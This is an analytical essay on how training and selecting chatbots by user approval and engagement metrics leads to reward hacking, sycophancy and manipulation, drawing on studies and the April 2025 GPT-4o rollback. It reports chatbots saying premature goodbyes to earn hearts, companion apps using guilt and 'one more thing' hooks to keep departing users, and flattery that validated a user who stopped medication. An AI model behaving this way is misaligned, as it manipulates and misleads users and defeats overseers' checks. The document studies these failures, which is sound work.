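A release gate based on P[Love] depends on P[Love] predicting hearts and on hearts indicating quality. In the notation used earlier, $R - H$ is the error in the first relationship and $H - V$ is the error in the second.

P[Love] still predicted the rise in hearts after the researchers had trained on it. Its average score rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error for the real rise in hearts. Someone worried only about overfitting to the reward model would have found the live test reassuring.

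The evidence for the second link was much weaker from the start. The correlation of 0.95 is not evidence for it, because both quantities it compares concern hearts. A rule that blocked any version with fewer hearts would have allowed both new versions, and a company that picked the version with the most hearts would have released the one that said goodbye to people who had just arrived.

Besides reading conversations, the researchers could check the helpfulness score for signs of a problem. The score was one of the training rewards rather than a held-out measure, so a rise in it, like a rise in hearts, could have come from either gaming or real improvement. But it fell, which is hard to explain by gaming of that score. The baseline was trained only for helpfulness and safety, so it may have had more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the helpfulness reward, and some of its lead on that score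 may not be real. Given the pointless farewells, though, a real loss of helpfulness seems more likely.

Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance between helpfulness and hearts, and reported no visible reward hacking in it. Its losses were small, but its rate of farewells nearly tripled. Like the aggressive version, it ended replies with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help, only about half as often as the baseline. Some users may prefer fewer of these questions, but the figures suggest that the moderate version shared the aggressive version's tendency to close conversations, though not strongly enough for a reader to notice it repeating itself.

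The researchers acknowledge that they cannot read conversations at scale and would miss subtler changes. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two rewards. A goodbye would then earn a reward only where the user expected one. They left this to future work, along with signals such as retention and trust.

### Turns, minutes and return visits

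Some companies optimise for engagement itself. An early and very large example is XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. Its developers, Zhou, Li and colleagues, state in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that they optimised it for the expected number of conversation turns per session, which was also their measure of success. The average rose from 5 turns in the first generation to 23 in the fourth. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the company's own study.

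Zhou and colleagues note that a chatbot can sometimes game the metric by prolonging a conversation with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" To guard against this, they averaged the metric over millions of users and typically one to six months. They say this "eliminates many possibilities of gaming the metric", because few people return to a chatbot that bores them.

Averaging over a long period protects against tricks that users come to dislike, provided that someone also counts the users. An average over sessions leaves out people who have stopped using the chatbot, so it could rise as bored users leave. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the number of active users. But a long average doesn't protect against behaviour that people continue to enjoy, such as the affirmation in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

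The XiaoIce figures were also hard to interpret when they did not change. The average stayed at 23 turns per session for the fifth and sixth generations. Zhou and colleagues explain that better empathy had lengthened sessions, while new skills such as controlling smart devices had shortened them by helping people finish sooner. On this account, the average did not reflect either improvement because their effects on session length cancelled out.

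The longest text conversation found lasted more than 29 hours and ran to 7,151 turns. This was an outstanding success by the metric, but the company limited sessions to 30 minutes for the sake of users' health, so in this case its staff trusted their own judgement over the metric.

Engagement metrics can also conflict with one another. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the chatbot Zo, found that the users with the longest sessions came back less often, while the most frequent users had shorter sessions. This is a correlation across users, so it does not show that longer conversations make people return less.

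An experiment by Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, comes closer to showing such a conflict. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used user behaviour to label replies, without human labellers. Their simplest scheme counted a reply as good if the user kept talking. They trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to pick the best of four candidate replies. They measured success mainly by conversation length, which was close to what they had trained the reward model to predict.

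In one test, new users got one of three reward models, or none, for thirty days. The table shows the change relative to having no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

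Someone choosing by conversation length would have picked the first model, which kept the fewest users of the three. Retention better reflected what the company ultimately wanted, but it took a month to measure, and Irvine and colleagues describe it as difficult and expensive to use. Factors other than the replies also affected conversation length. Adding a one-second delay made conversations 3 per cent shorter.

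None of these figures measures whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so engagement is close to its real purpose. That is a fair defence for this kind of product, since a long conversation is better evidence that someone was entertained than that they received correct advice.

Live engagement can expose a faulty reward model if the fault lies in how it predicts user behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot released in a series of versions, with reward models trained partly on user traffic. The developers compared each version with its predecessor in an A/B test. The twelfth version won more than 70 per cent of comparisons scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, but live engagement fell. The developers recognised this as overfitting.

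Engagement is harder to defend as a stand-in when the product is supposed to improve people's health. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI repeatedly rewrites the instructions for Ash, its mental health chatbot, tests the candidates on users and compares them mainly by next-day retention. The paper gives three reasons for calling retention an adequate proxy. The app records a return automatically, whereas the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression, takes effort to complete, and many people drop out. An earlier study of Ash found that people who used it more also improved more. Users also have to come back before the chatbot can do them any lasting good.

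The earlier study is useful evidence but not conclusive, because people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app. Even if use did cause improvement in the past, instructions selected for next-day retention could bring people back for reasons unrelated to recovery. The company also tracks other measures, including user ratings and the rate of problems in conversations. A later paper on Ash, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), uses retention as one part of a composite score and lists reward hacking among the problems it addresses.

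### When the user wants to leave

If a company rewards a chatbot for the time people spend with it, the chatbot can score higher by delaying people who are trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined whether companion apps do this and whether it works in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations, and more often in longer ones. To see how apps respond, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers classified the answers by hand and found emotional manipulation in 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's, an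 average of 37.4 per cent. They found none in the answers from the sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness companion.

The audit cannot show that the first five companies train their chatbots to maximise time spent. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai they talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might cling to the user without any training for engagement. Chai's result is another reason for caution, because the app had the lowest rate of the five even though its researchers had published a method for training on engagement two years earlier.

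The experiments show more clearly what a metric based on time would reward. In the main one, 1,161 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies, which the researchers had assigned at random. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, but participants could continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an exchange with a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it. (The neutral reply there was slightly different.)

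| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

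Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one did. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how angry, curious and guilty the reply had made them feel and how much they expected to enjoy continuing, then tested whether these explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of it after the reply that promised to say one more thing. Anger explained part of the extra messages after all five replies, apparently because some people stayed to complain. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement.

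Such analyses rely on participants' reports of their own feelings, and curiosity and enjoyment are hard to separate. A repeat of the experiment gives simpler evidence. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, those promised one more thing expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those given a neutral goodbye (57 versus 58 out of 100), but were more curious (68 versus 52). The effect on engagement was just as large after 5 minutes of conversation.

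The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. When a companion chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back after eight in the evening. An engagement metric would count all these messages as successes.

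These were short conversations with paid strangers, and a promise to say one more thing invites an answer. Some people who stayed to hear it may have been glad they did. Still, a company that ran the same comparison as an A/B test on time spent would have chosen the reply with the promise, without any evidence that users liked it better.

Waiting for users to tire of manipulation might not correct the choice either. The needy reply and the one about grabbing the user's arm made people much more inclined to stop using the app, so a metric averaged over months, like XiaoIce's, might well penalise those replies. But the reply that held people longest did not make them detectably more inclined to stop, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral one. These ratings came from people who had read a single exchange with an imaginary app, so they are only a rough guide to what real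 users would do after repeated promises of this kind.

Users gave Meta's chatbot hearts as they left, so training it for hearts made it say goodbye too soon. Training for time spent would instead reward a chatbot for prolonging conversations. Neither metric measures whether people had finished what they came to do. A company that tracked both might notice a problem, because early goodbyes would probably shorten sessions. Tracking both would be less likely to reveal flattery, which raised both ratings and willingness to return in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

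Some of the behaviour associated with long conversations is worrying in itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation, measured in messages, was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side. It was more than 50 per cent longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. People already attached to the chatbot may have both talked for longer and prompted such messages, so these figures do not show that the messages prolonged the conversations. But a reward model trained on conversation length would learn the correlation whatever its cause, just as P[Love] learned the one between hearts and farewells.

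Return visits have a similar weakness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses the term "decoupled dependency" for participants whose wish to use a chatbot grows over time as their enjoyment of it declines. Such a person might come back every day and so look like one of the product's most satisfied users.

### What people say they want

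Social media companies have optimised for engagement longer than chatbot companies have, and researchers have compared engagement on social media directly with what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm was known to rank tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage.

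For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the tweets in the chronological feed. Engagement therefore had some value as a proxy, but the improvement was tiny for a system that had made people spend more time on the platform in Twitter's own tests. Users rated the algorithm's political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. These choices were also much angrier and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. As with the small minority of users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a favourable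 average hid a group of cases that optimisation had made worse.

The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A feed also selects from what other people have written, while a chatbot can write whatever earns the reward. Still, the study shows, with real users and a known target, that people can engage more with material they say they would rather not see.

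Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preferences instead. They picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the twenty or so that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. If a good feed should do more than agree with its reader, stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy. The researchers got a better result by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility towards political opponents. The feed then became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

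## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Meta had tried its heart-trained versions in a randomised test, but OpenAI's update became the default for ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted within days, and in a longer post on 2 May.

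### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise and some worse replies. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. People tend to share the most extreme replies, so these examples cannot show how common the problem was. But OpenAI also concluded that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

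Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the earlier wording, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, the prompt encouraged the same fault as the training. Changing the prompt was quick but could not undo the training, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

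### Several changes at once

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

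OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. The combination could still go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the rewards together give a candid reply 0.6 points more than a flattering one, and that the thumbs reward and another change each cut that lead by 0.4 points. Either change alone leaves the candid reply 0.2 points ahead, so training still favours candour, but both together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead, so training favours flattery.

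In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and then over-optimised the chatbot for its score. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always increases the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, since the outcome of Meta's test depended on how much weight the researchers gave to hearts. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-model experiment, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own prompts, whereas a company can ask paid raters to judge replies to other people's prompts.

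OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither post compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward. The incident therefore does not show how much of the sycophancy the thumbs reward caused. It provides much better evidence about the checks, because OpenAI described them in detail.

### What the checks covered

| Check before release | What it measured | Overlap with the thumbs reward | Result |
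|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed test sets | None that OpenAI mentions | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | None that OpenAI mentions | No problem reported |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, patterns of use | Thumbs ratings served as both reward and check | Users seemed to like the update |
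| Expert testing | Whether replies felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's written rules | None that OpenAI mentions | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | The release process did not include one | | |

The A/B tests had the same error as the training reward, $H - V$, because the users who tried the update probably liked flattery as much as the users whose ratings had trained it.

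The offline and safety evaluations failed for another reason: they did not test for sycophancy. The update may well have been better at maths and coding, as the scores suggested, but a chatbot can solve an equation correctly and then encourage its user to stop taking their medication. Even if these checks were entirely independent of the thumbs reward, they could still provide no evidence about sycophancy. More maths questions would not have helped, and neither would more thumbs ratings.

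OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not part of its release process. Lambert argues that the company made its training more complex faster than it extended its evaluations. He also argues that the release was a mistake, though some people in the field thought OpenAI had intended the change and reversed it only because of the reaction.

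### Reports from inside the company

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously, for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. They report that engineers created many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

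If this is right, the A/B test served both as a final check and as a way to pick the winner from several candidates, as in the earlier example of a company with twenty chatbots. Users' approval would have influenced the update twice, first as a training reward and then as a rule for choosing between versions, and return visits would have become a target too.

By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product staff, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A spokesperson told them that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is sometimes true, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

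OpenAI had another reason for caution. With a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This shows that returning to a chatbot often is weak evidence of benefit. It does not show that heavy use harmed people, because those in difficulty may use a chatbot more.

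Lambert had heard from people who train chatbot behaviour at leading companies that they were not thinking about user retention at all. This and the Times report could both be true, because the people who train a model may not be the ones who choose between finished versions.

A Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), suggests that the update had a longer history, in which OpenAI relied increasingly on user feedback. People involved in training told the reporters that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the comparison website formerly called Chatbot Arena.

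This pattern could mean that the model had learned to please without becoming more useful, or that it had become better at everyday tasks such as drafting emails, which a science test would not measure. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates. If the April update was one of those updates, two of the three A/B measures in the table, thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, were also training signals.

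### The testers OpenAI overruled

Before the launch, some expert testers had doubts about the update, although its evaluations and A/B test results were good. OpenAI decided to release it, and later described this as the wrong call.

The testers were the more independent source. OpenAI does not mention using their opinions as a training reward, so the model had no known opportunity to learn what would please them. They also judged it against written rules and had less of a personal stake in its replies. A tester who invents a quarrel to see how the chatbot responds has little reason to enjoy being told they were right. Testers make mistakes too, but for different reasons, such as attachment to the old tone. OpenAI says some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

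It is easier to see afterwards that the testers' objections deserved more attention. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 sound updates. Only 8 of their 26 objections, or 31 per cent, would be correct, so a manager who overruled them would usually be right. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers objected to updates that turned out well. Lambert notes that odd models are common in AI development and that it can be hard to work out what is wrong with them.

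Even with these numbers, the good A/B result should not have settled the matter. If the suspected fault is one that users enjoy, they will probably like the update whether or not the testers are right, so their approval barely changes the 31 per cent. The same result would have been reassuring if the testers had suspected the chatbot of being rude. Whether OpenAI could have recognised this in April therefore depends on what the testers told it.

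OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told them that it had found HH "off", and they write that the team objected that HH was too eager to prolong the conversation and gave users over-the-top validation. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the team did raise over-the-top validation, OpenAI had enough information to see that the A/B test could not answer the objection. A 31 per cent chance of a serious fault would also be high for a product with hundreds of millions of users, when the alternative was to spend longer investigating.

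User feedback then helped expose a fault within two days that the A/B tests had missed. OpenAI does not specify which signals changed, but public complaints contain information that a thumbs-up rate lacks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. The user already knew the idea was bad, so the praise was evidence against the chatbot. The vocal critics were probably not typical users, and the average user may have continued to like the update.

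### Promises and a partial rollback

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Like XiaoIce's long averages, a measure of long-term satisfaction would not catch flattery that users go on enjoying. The changes in the second post deal more directly with the failure. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test certain updates before release.

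The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

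The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Digital Trends, summarising a later Journal report, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The April update was in use for only a few days, so these cases do not show what it did. They also do not establish whether the chatbot caused the crises, and OpenAI and others consider that an open question.

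### Training against sycophancy

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, says the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. It reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and to 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's preliminary figures from early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies from the main model became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

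A sycophancy score was now a training target too. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the model may have improved its score partly by learning what the grader misses. For instance, it might stop calling ideas brilliant but still endorse them in measured, academic language, which participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often mistook for objectivity. Testing on live traffic guards against a model that has only adapted to a fixed set of messages, but it does not correct for sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

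Users' reactions are some evidence that the change was real. Platformer reports a backlash when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o, and Schechner and colleagues report complaints about GPT-5's colder tone. Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. One of its admirers told him to take people's strong bonds with GPT-4o as "a measure of success". A company that judged its models by approval alone would have had to agree and count GPT-5's lower sycophancy as a fault.

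Commercial pressure to rely on user approval soon returned. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo the Journal obtained. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review. Fortune (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the company took account of users who had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and let people choose a friendlier style. It retired GPT-4o in early 2026 despite protests from a small group of devoted users.

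OpenAI extended its tests to conversations with people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. In September 2026 it published a set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench*. According to Digital Trends, the company reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI made all these measurements itself.

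OpenAI has since become more explicit about how some of its tests relate to training. A correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies which alignment evaluations, roughly tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the company built after training. The correction also warns that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable. Similar information about the GPT-5 sycophancy tests would make their figures easier to interpret.

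### Tests by outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI have also found improvement, though most of their tests cover delusions and mental health crises rather than everyday flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT group that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but a remaining weakness when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

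Another team tested five models by simulating a user with signs of delusion. 404 Media reports that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed worst. The safer models became more cautious as conversations continued, so long conversations do not necessarily make a chatbot more compliant.

The largest of these tests came from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies combined advice to seek support with the harmful material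 the user had asked for, so a check that only looked for a helpline number would have passed them. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. This gave the companies some influence over the test conversations, although Transluce did the evaluation.

*DelusionEval* (2026) instead gave each model 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, then measured how often the model's replies showed certain behaviours. The table gives some of the rates in per cent.

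| Model | Positive affirmation | Attributing grand significance | Dismissing counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 45.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8 | 22.3 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o, so OpenAI's models became worse on these measures before they improved. The models differ in many ways besides their use of feedback, so the table cannot show that user ratings caused the rise or that training against sycophancy caused the fall. Affirmation can be appropriate, and GPT-5.4 still offered it almost as often as GPT-4 Turbo did. GPT-5.4 improved more clearly on grand significance, which it attributed far less often.

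The conversations came from only 18 people, so the exact rates may not hold for other users. The researchers also found no consistent improvement with newer or larger models across the companies they tested. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41 per cent. Even a test on real transcripts can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is if the excerpts are short. Many tests also send messages through the programming interface meant for developers instead of the chat window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two routes for GPT-4o and GPT-5, because researchers almost never test the chat window that ordinary users use.

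## Ratings in logs of real conversations

Tests with simulated users or old transcripts show how a chatbot behaves, but not how its users would have rated that behaviour. Chatbot companies have records of both. When users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they also share the conversation with the company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared these ratings with a separate measure of whether the conversation could have led the user astray. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

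### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The researchers' separate measure is disempowerment. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or write a public comment for them that does not express their position.

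A transcript rarely reveals what someone values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured potential harm. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs if, for instance, the chatbot confirms a doubtful theory or claims to know what a stranger is thinking. It could distort their value judgements if they ask the chatbot to decide who is right or whether they are a good person. It could distort their actions if they hand over important personal decisions, or send messages the chatbot wrote without changing them. The advice may still be good. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who has great power over a patient's choices and usually uses it well.

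They call harm "actualised" when the conversation contains signs that it happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. The researchers did not read users' conversations themselves. Of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 110,233 passed the filter. The table combines the researchers' figures with those in Anthropic's summary of the research.

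| What the conversation might distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Fewer than one conversation in a thousand (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 per cent of use.

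The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice do not always return to say so. The filter also removed about 12 per cent of the conversations in which the full classifier would have found moderate or severe potential.

When a user's beliefs were at risk of being distorted, the chatbot most often agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED". It seldom invented facts. Users usually invited these answers by asking, for example, whether they were wrong or what to write to someone they were in love with, and they rarely objected to the answer.

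### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a different sample, 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 per cent of them. The next table compares flagged conversations with this baseline.

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
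|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Flagged conversations received more thumbs-up than average in all three categories, although they should have received fewer if users noticed these risks and disliked them. A company that monitored only the ratings would have had no warning.

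The lower ratings in the last column follow largely from how the classifier identified harmful actions. It relied partly on expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and someone who writes that is likely to click thumbs-down. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that users correct their judgement after acting on bad advice. They also do not show how often regret follows bad advice, or how many people had already clicked thumbs-up before they felt it. The figure for value judgements is even weaker evidence, because the researchers found no confirmed cases on which to check that classifier.

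The same problem affects the high rating for distorted beliefs, because one sign that a user had adopted a false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is also a compliment. Even so, people who still hold a false belief have no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that encouraged it, and most users in this group showed no regret. They resemble the users in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment who did not know that their booking had failed.

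*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 users who later reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per user. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. The study has no ratings and no comparison group, so it cannot show that sycophancy kept these people talking.

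### Other explanations for the higher ratings

The comparison shows that flagged risks and higher ratings tend to occur together in real use. It does not show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a colleague's glance meant love may be inclined to enjoy any answer. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to chatbots.

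The classifier was applied to the whole conversation up to the reply that the user rated, so the rating may also reflect something other than the risky part. A user could receive bad advice about a marriage, then ask for a recipe and click thumbs-up because the recipe was good. Conversation length could also partly explain both the flag and the rating, because many of the flagged conversations were very long and people who dislike a chatbot's answers tend to leave early.

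People also choose whether to rate at all. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users are pleased, in flagged and ordinary conversations alike. If pleased and displeased users are equally likely to click, the thumbs-up rate is 80 per cent. If displeased users in flagged conversations are half as likely to click as pleased ones, perhaps because they close the window in distress, the rate for those conversations rises to 89 per cent, even though the share of pleased users is the same.

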